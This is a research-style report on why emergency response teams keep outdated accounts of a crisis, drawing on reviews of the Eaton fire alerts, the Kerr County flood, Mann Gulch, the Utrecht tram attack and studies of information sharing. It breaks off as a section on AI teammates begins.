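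Such a forecast would have been rough, and possibly far off, because the gusts were the worst most responders had ever seen and the model would have been run on a 45-minute-old map. But a warning requires much less certainty than a decision about where to put an engine. If the model had estimated even a modest chance that the fire would reach the canyon mouth by morning, the cost-loss rule would probably have favoured telling people west of Lake Avenue to get ready.

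Citygate is right about that night, because neither feed reached the command post and an analyst there would have had nothing to correct the model with. That is a reason to connect the feeds, which the fire department has begun to do. According to Los Angeles County, the department has adopted FireGuard and is testing satellite imagery from the company OroraTech, which is meant to show embers as well as the main fire when aircraft can't fly.

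### What happened in the 11:24 phone call

Reviewers have argued most over a six-minute phone call. In the first version of its review, McChrystal Group reported that fire department staff in the field remembered suggesting to command, a little before midnight, that evacuation orders go out for the Altadena foothills as far west as the city of La Cañada because of the wind. Command staff did not remember this. If it happened, the county had an explicit request to evacuate the western foothills more than three hours before it did so.

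Citygate then obtained the text messages. The operations chief phoned the incident commander at 11:24 (McChrystal Group says 11:23). At 11:30 the chief texted two zone codes and "Add those zones". The commander replied that he had them and that they were "In the queue at OEM", the county's Office of Emergency Management. At 11:32 the chief added, "All along the foothill". Both zones are in Sierra Madre, at the eastern end of the fire, and Citygate concluded that the whole conversation was about the east. McChrystal Group amended its paragraph to say that the texts don't confirm the suggestion about Altadena, but it kept the recollection and changed none of its findings.

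The texts are good evidence of what the chief wanted at 11:30, but weaker evidence of the rest of the call, which nobody seems to have recorded. Citygate accepted no recollection without supporting evidence. That protects an inquiry from faulty memories a year later, but it also excludes any suggestion that somebody made aloud and never wrote down.

Citygate has a better argument. The two officers spoke four more times by 12:34 a.m., and neither reports that west Altadena came up. An officer who had asked for a large evacuation and seen nothing happen would surely have asked again.

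This is persuasive only if the chief knew that nothing had happened, and the texts suggest he did not. He asked for orders that the county had sent 22 minutes earlier, and the commander's reply reads as though he too thought they were still waiting. If two senior officers could be unaware of an order that had gone out, the chief could also have believed that an order had gone out when it had not. The reviews also differ on where the caller was. McChrystal places the staff who made the suggestion in Altadena, while Citygate places the operations chief east of Kinneloa Mesa, on the other side of Eaton Canyon.

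The surviving evidence is not enough to establish what the two officers said. It favors Citygate's account, but less strongly than the report's wording implies. The larger question, whether responders collectively had enough information to warn west Altadena sooner, doesn't depend on which account is right.

### When did the fire reach the west?

The time at which anyone knew the fire had spread west differs by hours, depending on whether "west" means west of the fire's origin or west of Lake Avenue. The Fire Safety Research Institute, a non-profit that investigated the fires for California's governor, published a timeline in November 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times, it notes "fire spread to the west" from 9:30 p.m., which the newspaper described as a sign of danger almost six hours before any alert. But the spot fires in question were west of the fire's origin, which was more than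 a mile east of Lake Avenue, so they could still have been well east of the avenue.

Emergency callers had reported fire west of Lake Avenue by 10:50 p.m. Los Angeles County's extract from the McChrystal review says that none of the places they named appears in the state's inspections of damaged buildings. It lists the first confirmed building fire west of the avenue at 12:55 a.m., at a house on East Las Flores Drive. The inspections can confirm that a house burned, but they can't show that the callers were wrong, because a caller may have seen a burning tree or flames on the hillside above. Citygate's log also includes a report from the battalion chief, a trained observer, at 11:49 p.m., about an hour before the first confirmed building fire.

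The main front reached the avenue much later. It was still about two blocks east at 3:53, and by 5:13 it had gone about a block past. Citygate relied on this timing to find that there was "no failure" by command and that orders went out ahead of the front. The orders went out an hour and three-quarters before the front arrived, but two and a half hours after the first house fire.

California's State Auditor instead judged alerts by how far the fire was from a zone when its alert went out. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that one Eaton fire zone got no phone alert for its evacuation order. Nine groups of zones got theirs only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 deaths happened in those nine groups. These findings show that "ahead of the front" was a weak standard of safety, but they don't prove that the delay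 caused the deaths, since the fastest-burning areas would have had the least notice and the greatest danger anyway.

The reviews also disagree about the wind, and therefore about how much notice was possible. McChrystal describes a sudden shift in the fire's direction at around 3:00 a.m., which would have given almost no notice of the danger to the west. Citygate's data show the wind in Rubio Canyon turning at 11:20 p.m. and the fire entering the canyon between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. By that timeline, the danger built over several hours, out of sight. Citygate's version is probably closer to the truth because it rests on time-stamped instruments. It also reflects worse on the county than McChrystal's does, although Citygate is the reviewer that found no failure.

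They also disagree on whether the electricity was off. McChrystal describes power shutoffs that darkened the streets. Citygate thinks the power was very likely still on in much of Altadena, partly because radio traffic mentioned it. Live power would explain the early fires that Citygate blames on fallen lines. A house fire started by an ember means that the wildfire is approaching, but one started by a broken wire may not. An officer who heard "house on fire west of Lake Avenue" over the radio could not have known which it was.

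The reviewers disagree about who saw the fire at 2:18. McChrystal says that fire department staff reported it over the radio and set off for the command post to explain, though nobody there could confirm that they arrived. Citygate attributes the sighting to sheriff's deputies in its log. Both groups could have seen the fire. Either way, command learned of this turning point because an officer overheard a report of it.

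### Whose evidence counts

| Account | Who asked for it | What it rests on | What it says about west Altadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal Group, September 2025, amended May 2026 | County supervisors | Interviews with responders, emergency calls, alerts, damage inspections | Orders came before the main front; staff disagree about an earlier suggestion |
| Fire Safety Research Institute timeline, November 2025 | The governor's office | Records, witness statements, discussions with agencies | Fire was spreading west of its origin by 9:30 p.m.; gives no reason for the delay |
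| Citygate for Los Angeles County, May 2026 | County fire department, through the county's lawyers | 14 interviews with officials, phone logs and texts, dispatch logs, satellite maps | No failure by command |
| State Auditor, December 2026 | The state | Alert times against the fire's distance | Alerts reached nine groups of zones late |

Citygate's client was the department whose decisions it was judging, so its findings should be read with care. Its log is detailed enough for readers to dispute those findings, however, and much of the criticism here draws on that log. A more serious limit is that Citygate lists no interviews with residents. Its 14 interviews were with fire, sheriff's and emergency management staff, though it also read residents' published recollections and found some of them very credible.

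Public anger over late and inconsistent alerts prompted the McChrystal review, according to The South Pasadenan, and the review did not end that anger. Judy Chu, who represents the area in Congress, called the report "disturbing" and said it "raises more questions than it answers". Some residents regard Lake Avenue as a dividing line between two communities. Citygate says that planners chose the avenue as a zone boundary because long streets are convenient for that purpose, and that it found no sign that race, age or wealth influenced the zones or the decisions.

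That answers a charge about intentions, but it doesn't address the greater danger that the same delay poses to people who need longer to leave. The evacuation of a retirement home two blocks west of Lake Avenue began at 4:00 a.m. and took hours because many residents could not manage the stairs. The audit found that most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton fire and the Palisades fire, which burned on the other side of Los Angeles that day, were over 50 or had potential disabilities.

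McChrystal found that the phrase "The fire is moving east" also spread among West Altadena residents on social media and made some reluctant to leave. The fire did move east for most of the evening, and crews were still radioing the same thing to the operations chief at 12:54 a.m., a minute before a deputy reported the house on East Las Flores Drive.

The Fire Safety Research Institute's second report, announced on 2 October 2026 in *Read the Full Incident Analysis of the January 2025 Southern California Fires* (2026), contains 175 findings and 266 recommendations. It draws on a wider range of evidence than the county's reviews, including radio traffic, vehicle locations, and interviews and surveys of residents. It attributes the outcome to many connected systems rather than to any single failure, lists situational awareness among the weak points, and calls for stronger "operational intelligence".

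### A specialist for intelligence

Citygate proposes a new role for very dangerous fires. At the start of the fire, the department would name a technical specialist who only gathers and interprets information and does not direct crews. The specialist would tell command whether its strategy was still working and, if it wasn't, identify the alerts needed well in advance. The fire department supports the idea.

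One way to judge it is to ask what such a specialist could have known that night without new technology. Citygate's log has seven entries from west of Lake Avenue between 11:40 p.m. and 12:57 a.m. Three concern Glenrose Avenue: a request to evacuate an address, a call from an elderly woman on the same block seven minutes later, and the battalion chief's report of a fire at the nearest corner. Two concern East Las Flores Drive. If possible repeats are counted once, the seven entries cover four places. Fires were reported at three of them, and deputies wanted help with an evacuation at the fourth.

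A specialist plotting each report on the evacuation map would not have needed foresight to notice the four places, although they were few among the reports coming in from all over the foothills and are easier to pick out in hindsight. All four were outside every zone that had received an alert, while command's strategy assumed that the fire was inside those zones. A fifth sign came at 1:00 a.m., when deputies began to clear streets west of the avenue. If command had started the same 67-minute process at 12:57, the orders would have gone out at about 2:04, about 80 minutes earlier than they did. A warning might have gone out sooner, since it does not require anyone to leave.

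Citygate's finding that command could not reasonably have acted sooner is therefore fair for 10:50 or 11:24 p.m., but much harder to accept for 1:00 a.m., at least for a warning. It is unclear what the incident commander had personally heard by then, and some of the reports may have stayed on the sheriff's side, but the response as a whole had enough information to justify a warning.

The Incident Command System already gives this job to its planning section, and Citygate doesn't explain why a new post would do better than a properly staffed planning section. The best answer is probably that the specialist would have the standing task of questioning the strategy, which a planning section preparing the next day's plan does not. Citygate also gives no example of a fire where such a post made a difference.

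A specialist can fail in the same way as everyone else, because with only the fire department's radio she would have heard mostly about the east. She would need the sheriff's channel, the emergency calls, a seat near the county's agency representative, and now the FireGuard maps. Software could do much of the plotting and flag any report from outside the alerted zones, so that she could phone the battalion chief on Glenrose Avenue and ask what he thought had started the fire.

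She would also need people to tell her what they notice. The Institute's second report gives an example from the Los Angeles Fire Department, which serves the city. According to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026), the department's crews contained a small blaze, the Lachman fire, on 1 January 2025. A captain reportedly saw smoke afterwards, others found no hot spots, and a battalion chief ordered the hoses removed. The fire kept burning underground and days later became the Palisades fire. The investigators want firefighters to feel able to report such concerns and commanders to resolve them before crews leave.

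The post would cost little, and on this evidence the county should try it. It would work better with a rule agreed in advance, for example that two separate building fires outside the alerted zones trigger a warning for the zones they are in. Without such a rule, the specialist would have to persuade the commander at one in the morning, while 30 houses are burning.

### The Guadalupe River, July 2025

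Six months later, a flood on the Guadalupe River killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, many of them at riverside camps and cabins. The warning problem there was almost the reverse.

The National Weather Service had the forecast and published it. Its local office issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July and a flash flood warning, which went to mobile phones, at 1:14 a.m. on the 4th. It raised the warning to a flash flood emergency at 4:03. The US Geological Survey had a gauge at Hunt, upstream of the county seat, with readings that anyone could see online. The river there rose more than 20 feet in about two hours before the gauge stopped transmitting. The two dispatchers on duty in Kerrville had the calls from the field, and took more than 400 over the first hours of the flood.

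The breakdown was among the local officials who could have put this information together. The county's emergency management coordinator told state legislators at a hearing that July that he had been ill and was asleep until about 5:30 a.m. Shortly after 4:20, a volunteer firefighter radioed to ask for a mass alert to residents of Hunt, and the dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it.

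Command in Altadena was awake and working hard but could not see the mountains, whereas in Kerr County the forecast and gauge readings were available. An intelligence specialist of the kind Citygate proposes would have had everything she needed there by about 3:00 a.m., if someone had put her on duty the evening before on the basis of a flood watch alone.

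## Why do some teams keep a wrong account when others have better information?

At the Eaton fire, command kept planning for a fire in the east after callers and deputies had reported it in the west. Teams make this kind of mistake for two main reasons. The people with better information may have no quick way to pass it on. A team that already has an explanation also tends to interpret new information to fit it, so a report may arrive without changing the team's account. Researchers have looked at both reasons in studies of sense-making, the process by which people build and revise a plausible account of a confusing situation.

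### Acting on a plausible account

Much of the theory comes from Karl Weick, who also helped describe swift trust. He argued that people in a confusing situation look for an account that is plausible enough to act on, and that accuracy comes second. This account is their frame. Suppose a dispatcher takes three calls about smoke near a paint factory. She settles on "factory fire" and sends two engines. Within minutes she has crews who can see the building, so she learns more than if she had waited until she was sure.

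The frame also affects how she interprets the next call. A fourth caller reports a strong chemical smell, which seems to confirm the factory fire, although a tanker leaking on the road outside would explain the smell just as well.

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) distinguishes sensemaking from decision-making. A team making a decision has a clear question, such as which road to close, while a team still making sense of events doesn't yet know which questions to ask. An organisation can therefore choose well among its options and still fail because it has misread the situation.

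### The fire at Mann Gulch

Weick's case was a wildfire that killed 13 men in Montana on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch that afternoon and joined a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. Their radio smashed when its parachute failed to open. The spotters on the plane had expected what smokejumpers called a "10:00 fire", one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning.

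Some of the men grew uneasy as the fire burned more fiercely than a 10:00 fire should. But they saw that the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with the ranger and that a crew member was taking photographs, so they concluded that the fire couldn't be very serious. In fact Dodge was more worried than they were. He had scouted ahead and feared that the forest where they had landed might be a death trap, so he had sent the crew across the gulch.

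Soon after Dodge returned to the head of the line at 5:40 p.m., he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning 200 yards in front of them. Nobody else saw it. He turned the crew around and led them up a steep slope of tall grass. The flames behind them were 30 feet high and soon moving at about seven miles an hour. He shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in their path and told them to lie down in the burned area, where the main fire would have no fuel, but none of them did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men escaped through a gap in the rock at the top of the ridge, and the other 13 died.

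Weick thinks the crew's frame had failed and they had nothing to replace it with, so each new event made less sense than the one before. He thinks their organisation had also broken down. The second-in-command, who normally walked at the back and repeated orders to check that everyone had understood, had been leading the line. Weick argues that men who had just thrown away their tools no longer felt like a fire crew with a foreman to obey. When Dodge gave the order that would have saved them, at least one of them thought he had "gone nuts".

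A simpler explanation is that the crew at Mann Gulch did not know what the escape fire was for, since fire services adopted it as a standard tactic only afterward. A man with a minute to escape who sees his foreman light a fire in front of him has good reason to run, even if he still feels like a firefighter, so a crew in perfect order might have refused too.

The evidence is thin, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Weick took his facts from Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean started collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge had already died. He took the two other survivors back to the gulch and found that they remembered their escape less accurately than what came after it. A member of the official inquiry had also persuaded witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. Nobody could ask those who died what dropping their tools had meant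 to them, and Weick writes only of what they "may have felt".

In the blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a critic worries about how much sense-making research, and the advice organisations take from it, depends on whether Weick read the Mann Gulch fire correctly. Researchers still start from his account, as Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) do in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, a study of a fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. Mann Gulch is best treated as a clear illustration of how a frame can fail, but evidence for Weick's theory has to come from events with more witnesses.

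### Why nobody can gather it all

The crew at Mann Gulch was one small group on one hillside. Larger responses have further problems. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three major disasters. The common causes he found were rigid beliefs inside institutions, neglected complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" events that drew attention away from the real danger.

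Turner also used the term "variable disjunction of information" for a situation in which each party holds a slightly different set of facts and nobody has the time or staff to combine enough of them. Wolbers, Treurniet and Boersma (2023), in *A Decade of Netcentric Crisis Management*, reach the same conclusion about the Dutch crisis system. They think that attempts to compile a complete factual picture during a fast crisis are bound to fail, because the situation will probably change before the picture is finished.

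If every team talks to every other, three teams need 3 conversations and ten teams need 45. At five minutes per conversation, each of the ten teams would spend 45 minutes on the phone in every round. No team can do that during an emergency, so they send reports instead or stop talking.

### The Utrecht tram attack

On the morning of 18 March 2019, a man opened fire in a tram in the Dutch city of Utrecht. He shot six people, four of whom died. For *Understanding distributed sensemaking in crisis management*, Wolbers (2021) interviewed 25 crisis managers from ten teams about what they knew that day and when they knew it. Each interview lasted up to two hours and went over the events several times, using a method that Klein had developed with fire commanders. Wolbers checked the answers against the managers' notes, many of which were timestamped, and against official timelines.

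The first emergency call came at 10:42 a.m., and the first callers described one man with a long gun. Officers of the police Special Intervention Unit arrived at 10:59 and heard further accounts from people near the tram. One witness had seen a man shooting, another had seen a man getting into a car, and a third had seen a man getting in on the passenger side. Builders thought a man had gone into a porch, leaving a trail of blood. Together, these reports suggested that four gunmen were moving around the city.

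At about the same time, an intelligence officer was watching a livestream by a man who seemed to be on his way to a mosque to kill people. A gunman had attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, days earlier. At 11:10 the police dispatch centre activated its plan for a terrorist attack, which brought in many more command teams. Those teams began by assuming there were several attackers, and they had not heard the first callers describe a single attacker.

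The table compares what police officers learned with what reached the strategic team, the group around the mayor that decided on citywide measures.

| Time | Event | Did the strategic team know at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:26 a.m. | Intervention officers clear the mosque | No |
| 11:30 | The Intervention Unit concludes that the attack took place at one main location, around the tram | No |
| 12:10 p.m. | Investigators establish that the livestream is an old post | No |
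| 12:15 | Officers find the getaway car, with a letter inside that names the suspect | No |
| 12:32 | Someone reports a hostage-taking at a bank | Yes |
| 12:41 | The Intervention Unit reports that the bank was a false alarm | No |
| 12:45 | The mayor, the public prosecutor and the police chief of operations decide to lock down the city | Yes |
| 2:54 | The mayor announces the lockdown by video | Yes |
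| About 3:07 | The strategic team decides to lift it | Yes |
| 4:38 | Officials tell the public that people can go out again | Yes |
| 6:19 | Police arrest the suspect, who turns out to have acted alone | By a note, during a press conference |

The bank was a decoy in Turner's sense. It fitted the frame, it arrived 13 minutes before the decision, and the correction went elsewhere.

A phone call changed the strategic team's mind. The police chief of operations rang the commander of the Criminal Investigation Unit to ask whether the lockdown could end. The commander replied, "is there a lockdown?" The investigators had been so absorbed in the manhunt that they had not heard about it. The chief put him on the loudspeaker, the commander described what his unit had found, and during that call the team dropped the account it had held for hours.

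The lockdown may still have been the right decision. An armed man who had shot six people was free in the city at 12:45 and still free when officials let people out again at 4:38. Under the cost-loss rule, one gunman at large might justify keeping people indoors as well as four would. The interviews show that the strategic team relied on an account that others had already dropped, but not that a better account would have changed its decision. The delays were more clearly harmful. For more than two hours after the decision, before anyone in the city had heard of it, one call to the investigators would have given the team a chance to reconsider.

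### From conversation to reporting

Wolbers attributes the failure to five factors: interdependence between teams, sensitivity to operations, plausibility, hierarchy and identity. Interdependence, or how teams depend on one another to get work done, matters most to the rest of his argument. He uses the organisational theorist James Thompson's three types of interdependence and Weick's suggestion that each encourages a different kind of thinking.

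| Type | How the teams work | Thinking that Weick links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | They go back and forth and adjust to one another | Doubt, questions and argument |
| Sequential | One passes its results to the next along a fixed path | Memorised rules of the form "if this, then that" |
| Pooled | Each does its own part, with little contact | Stereotypes |

A command structure normally relies on sequential contact, in which reports go up and orders come down. Wolbers found that contact became mostly pooled as more teams joined the Utrecht response. One officer on the police general command staff also had to keep in touch with the investigators. He ran up and down the stairs between the two groups until their meetings overlapped and he couldn't attend both. When the police commander at the tram finally reached a colleague at headquarters, the colleague said he was overworked and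 had no time for him.

Teams can also keep a wrong account for weeks. In 1999, people in New York began dying of an unfamiliar illness, later identified as West Nile virus. Laboratories in several states each held part of the evidence, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept to a wrong diagnosis for three weeks. Weick, whose later study Wolbers summarises, blamed poor links between the laboratories.

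Sensitivity to operations means staying in touch with what is happening at the scene. Crisis managers learn to avoid getting lost in operational detail. This is sensible advice for a mayor, but it can leave a senior team in what researchers call the "bunker syndrome", where members mostly confirm one another's view. Such a team may also take silence to mean that nothing has changed, because it assumes it would have heard any news.

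Dispatchers made a related mistake early in the day. The coordinator assumed that the terrorism plan would alert the senior level, and saw no need yet to alert the field command team, which he thought he could do at any time. Nobody alerted the team for about half an hour. Then, fearing more attackers, he sent it to the regional crisis centre instead of the tram. The medical commander, who was already at the tram, also got a pager message to go to the crisis centre and wondered whether anybody there knew what was happening at the scene. The field command team reached the tram an hour and a half late, after the victims had left. The belief that there were several gunmen had kept the team away from the scene, where it could have learned that this was wrong.

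Wolbers uses "plausibility" to mean a willingness to work with unconfirmed information. The general command staff accepted only validated information, and the people reporting to its investigation commander held back news until they had checked it. As a result, a liaison officer from the Intervention Unit, who sat in the same meetings with a live radio link to the officers on the street, mentioned things the commander had never heard. Meanwhile, the report of several gunmen, also unconfirmed, continued to guide decisions because it had arrived first.

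This explanation is the most useful of the five for anyone designing a response because it suggests a specific remedy. A team that demands proof of a correction should demand the same proof of the account it already holds. Otherwise, it will keep the first account by default. Passing on unconfirmed reports is also risky, since the account of four gunmen began that way. Labeling each report with its source, the time and whether it is confirmed would help with both problems. For example, "Intervention Unit thinks one location, not confirmed, 11:30" takes seconds to say.

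Rank affected who could persuade a team to give up its account. Earlier research on wildland firefighting and other dangerous work found that people keep quiet in front of senior officers because they assume the officers have a better overview. In Utrecht, the strategic team gave up its account only when a high-ranking commander contradicted it.

A team's identity is how it sees itself. The Intervention Unit, which prides itself on acting fast, had the suspect's address at about 12:30 p.m. and wanted to go in immediately. The Criminal Investigation Unit saw itself as careful and held off while it mapped the suspect's contacts. Officers raided three addresses simultaneously in the early evening, after investigators had traced a bank transaction to one of the houses under watch.

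Wolbers treats this dispute as a clash of identities, but both sides also had good arguments. An early raid would have ended the danger hours sooner if the man was alone, but a raid on the wrong house could have warned any accomplices. The choice depended on how likely accomplices were, which was also what the strategic team most needed to know. The police chief of operations complained afterwards that nobody had put the question of a raid to that team.

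Roles shape how people interpret information. For *Sensemaking questions in crisis response teams*, Kalkman (2019) ran six exercises with Dutch officers from the police, fire, health and municipal services and the armed forces. In one scenario, the balconies of a concert hall had collapsed, and nobody knew whether the cause was a bomb or bad construction. The officers asked what had happened, but also what their own role was and what difference their actions could make. Kalkman had drawn these three questions from earlier theory before the exercises, so the exercises illustrate his idea more than they test it.

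### How far to trust the Utrecht study

Memory is one limit on this evidence. van Ruijven (2016), in *Multidisciplinary emergency management*, warns that responders may recall events poorly under pressure and may reshape them, deliberately or not, to make their actions seem more logical in hindsight. Wolbers reduced this risk by interviewing many people soon after the attack and checking times, but he could not remove it because the interviewees already knew that there had been one gunman. An officer who had been unsure at noon might sincerely remember being sure.

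The choice of cases is a more serious limit. Wolbers compares Utrecht with other attacks in which responders kept to an account that the evidence no longer supported. In Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik drove through two roadblocks on his way to Utøya when the command centre already had his car's number plate. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, medics stayed back for more than three hours for fear of attackers whom armed police had stopped after about ten minutes. These cases are well known because the response went badly. Testing whether one-way reporting causes such failures would also require cases in which responders relied on it and the response went well, and there are probably many.

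One case also can't show how much each of the five factors contributed. If the strategic team had been given the investigators' phone number and a rule to call them before issuing any citywide order, rank and identity might not have mattered.

Wolbers suggests some small repairs. Liaison officers could work across the layers of command, someone in each team could watch for errors such as the bunker syndrome, and teams could set aside moments to phone one another. He also raises the possibility of redesigning command so that leadership moves between groups as the situation demands. Nobody has tested either approach against the problems he found, but the phone calls are easier to try, and a call worked on the day.

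### Groups discuss what everybody knows

Putting the right people in one room would have solved the problem of distance in Utrecht but not every problem, because groups also make poor use of knowledge that is already in the room. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenter divides the facts among the members so that each starts out preferring the wrong option, and the group can find the best one only by combining what each member alone knows.

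Suppose three officers have to choose between two shelters. The school has three advantages, which all three officers know. The sports hall has six, but each officer knows a different two. Each officer therefore knows of three advantages for the school and two for the hall, and prefers the school. If they pooled what they knew, they would count six for the hall and three for the school, and prefer the hall.

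The officers probably won't pool everything they know. If each has a 20% chance of mentioning any point he knows, a point that only one officer knows comes up 20% of the time, while a point that all three know comes up about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). On average, each officer hears 0.8 of the four points about the hall that he didn't already know, so he ends the meeting with three points for the school and 2.8 for the hall, and still prefers the school. In a meeting of ten people, a point that everyone knows would come up 89% of the time, but a point that one person knows would still come up only 20% of the time.

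This is a simple version of the model that Stasser and Titus proposed. Everyone in it speaks honestly and at random, so a team can keep a wrong account without any stubbornness or rivalry. Real groups can do worse, because discussion often strengthens the preferences members already had.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) is the best summary of the evidence, combining 72 studies with 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Teams that shared more information performed better in every kind of task, discussion and performance measure that it compared. It treats whether a group brings out facts that only one member had separately from how openly members talk in general, though people often confuse the two.

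Teams shared more information when the task had a demonstrably correct answer, the discussion was structured, and members cooperated. They shared less when members had different knowledge and backgrounds. Most of these conditions are unfavorable for emergency teams, which bring together different professions by design and cannot show which answer is correct at the time. Structure is the one condition a commander can easily change, for instance by asking each officer in turn for something the others may not know.

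Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) reviewed 94 studies and found that teams working through screens and phones were better at sharing facts that only one member had, but less open overall. A shared log may therefore help teams collect the occasional fact that nobody would mention in a meeting, though it may not be a good replacement for meeting.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also examined how much a team's collective knowledge matters. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), they combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, meaning how a team organises and distributes the knowledge it needs. Team cognition had strong positive relationships with how well members worked together, how motivated they were and how well they performed. It still predicted performance after the researchers accounted for teamwork and motivation.

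Some of the 65 studies measured how similar members' understanding was, which is close to Endsley's shared awareness. Others measured transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, which is closer to the position of Stanton and colleagues. Only four measured both, so there is little evidence about which a team should build when it has time for only one.

These are correlations, and a team that is doing well may find it easier to talk openly and agree. Much of the work on sharing also comes from short laboratory tasks, and the hidden profile is artificial, since real facts seldom line up so neatly against the best choice. But experience doesn't seem to protect people. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to real board members instead of students, and the results suggested that the board members did not realise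 their decision-making was biased. If emergency officers are the same, asking them after an incident whether they shared everything will not uncover the problem.

One remedy experimenters have tried is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preference. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups with free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the best option is better hidden. An emergency team has to carry out its decision together within minutes, so ill feeling could do more harm there than in a laboratory. This may be a reason to give the job to somebody outside the chain of command, like the intelligence specialist proposed after the Eaton fire.

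### When one interpretation answers another

Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) studied how real crisis teams talk. They filmed twelve teams in a simulated emergency at the Port of Rotterdam, according to *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, a summary on the team-research website Psych Safety. The scenario lasted about three hours and involved a large traffic accident with leaking chemicals and casualties. Fire, police and medical officers each had part of the information.

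The researchers split the recordings into ten-second intervals and labelled what people were doing in each. The labels included facts ("the tanker is leaking"), interpretations ("so the crews can't reach the cars"), projections ("the cloud will reach the houses within the hour"), decisions, questions and commands. Meetings had three phases, in which members first settled how to proceed, then shared information, then made decisions. Trainers rated the teams' performance, and the researchers compared the higher-rated half with the rest.

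Good teams spent longer on the first two phases and then decided faster, though they did not share more facts or more of anything else. During the decision phase, they were also nearly three times as likely as other teams to follow one member's interpretation directly with another's.

A made-up exchange shows why this might matter. The fire officer says that the leak is small, so the scene is under control. If the police officer replies with another fact, such as that the motorway has four lanes, neither statement is challenged and their disagreement goes unnoticed. If he replies that he takes this to mean he can reopen the motorway, the fire officer can correct him and explain that the road must stay closed until the tanker is empty. The services' interpretations conflict more often than their facts do, and a team can find the conflict only when the second person says how he understood the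 first person's remark. Officers bargain in the same way in the trading zone that Wolbers and Boersma describe, and the phone call that ended the lockdown in Utrecht was the same kind of exchange.

The finding is suggestive, but the study had only six teams in each half, and the trainers may have given higher ratings to teams whose meetings looked thoughtful. Six kinds of behaviour can follow one another in 36 ways, so if researchers tested all of them at the usual 5% threshold, about two would seem to matter by chance.

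The labelling also depended mostly on one person. A second coder checked two of the twelve sessions, and the two coders reached a kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two coders agree on 42% of intervals, for example, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 85%. That level of agreement is respectable for such material, but it doesn't show that the main coder applied the same standard in the other ten sessions.

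Other research on similar teams supports the same conclusion but is not conclusive. Psych Safety's *Crisis-Ready Teams*, a summary of a book that Waller later wrote with Seth Kaplan, reports that strong teams from mixed professions start more slowly because their members draw different conclusions from the same facts and have to voice those conclusions to compare them. Since Waller worked on both, this is not separate confirmation. Selma van der Haar and her colleagues offer more independent support. They studied 17 emergency command teams in a realistic exercise and found that the leaders of effective teams did more to structure the discussion, especially early on. These leaders encouraged useful disagreement by clarifying what people had said and by giving summaries that ended in a decision or a command.

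Too much structure could also become a problem. David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, measured how predictable the behaviour of emergency medical teams was from moment to moment, before and after training. The best teams spent more of their time in orderly patterns, but they also moved in and out of those patterns more often. When order broke down, members of the best teams spoke up and monitored the situation, while members of weaker teams showed less initiative.

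A common weakness of the Rotterdam teams was that they almost never said what might happen next. Psych Safety reports that they made no projections in the first two phases of the meetings, and that the average team made only two or three during the decision phase. Their decisions about the leaking chemicals depended on where they expected the leak to go, and each officer may have expected something different. A leader could bring out these expectations before the vote by asking every officer what they think the scene will look like in an hour.

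## Do teams with an AI member or adviser keep better track of events?

One small experiment with drone pilots clearly shows that an AI assistant can help someone notice a problem they would otherwise miss. There is much less evidence that an AI member helps a team get information to whoever needs it, which is what went wrong in Manchester and Utrecht. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so they are a better guide to how people behave around an AI than to what an AI can now do.

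### How to measure a team's awareness

Researchers use four main methods, which can produce different results for the same team. The table applies each one to the flooded bridge, where a boat crew sees branches piling up against a pier and the engineer needs to know about it.

| Method | How it would work at the bridge | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and question | Stop the exercise without warning at 1:10, blank the screens and ask everyone when the bridge will become unsafe | Whether the engineer was about to get a phone call or would never have got one |
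| Ratings | Ask members or observers how well the team understands the situation | Whatever the people giving the ratings don't know about |
| Communication analysis | Record who told whom about the branches, and whether anybody had to ask | Wordless signals, and whether the message was true |
| Staged disruption | Plant the branches as a surprise and time how long the team takes to close the bridge | Why a team failed, and any problem the experimenter did not think of |

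Endsley developed the best-known freeze test. It gives the most dependable scores in a simulation, but it can underrate teams that rely on their equipment. An officer who always checks the map for road closures may fail the question when the test hides the map, even though he could find the answer on it in two seconds. This matters particularly for human-AI teams, because one reason to use an AI is to reduce how much people need to remember.

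Staged disruptions fit the theory of distributed awareness best because they test whether the team noticed a change in time and whether the people who needed to act did so. The ambulance dispatcher can pass the test without knowing anything about branches, as long as her ambulances take the northern road.

### An AI pilot in a crew of three

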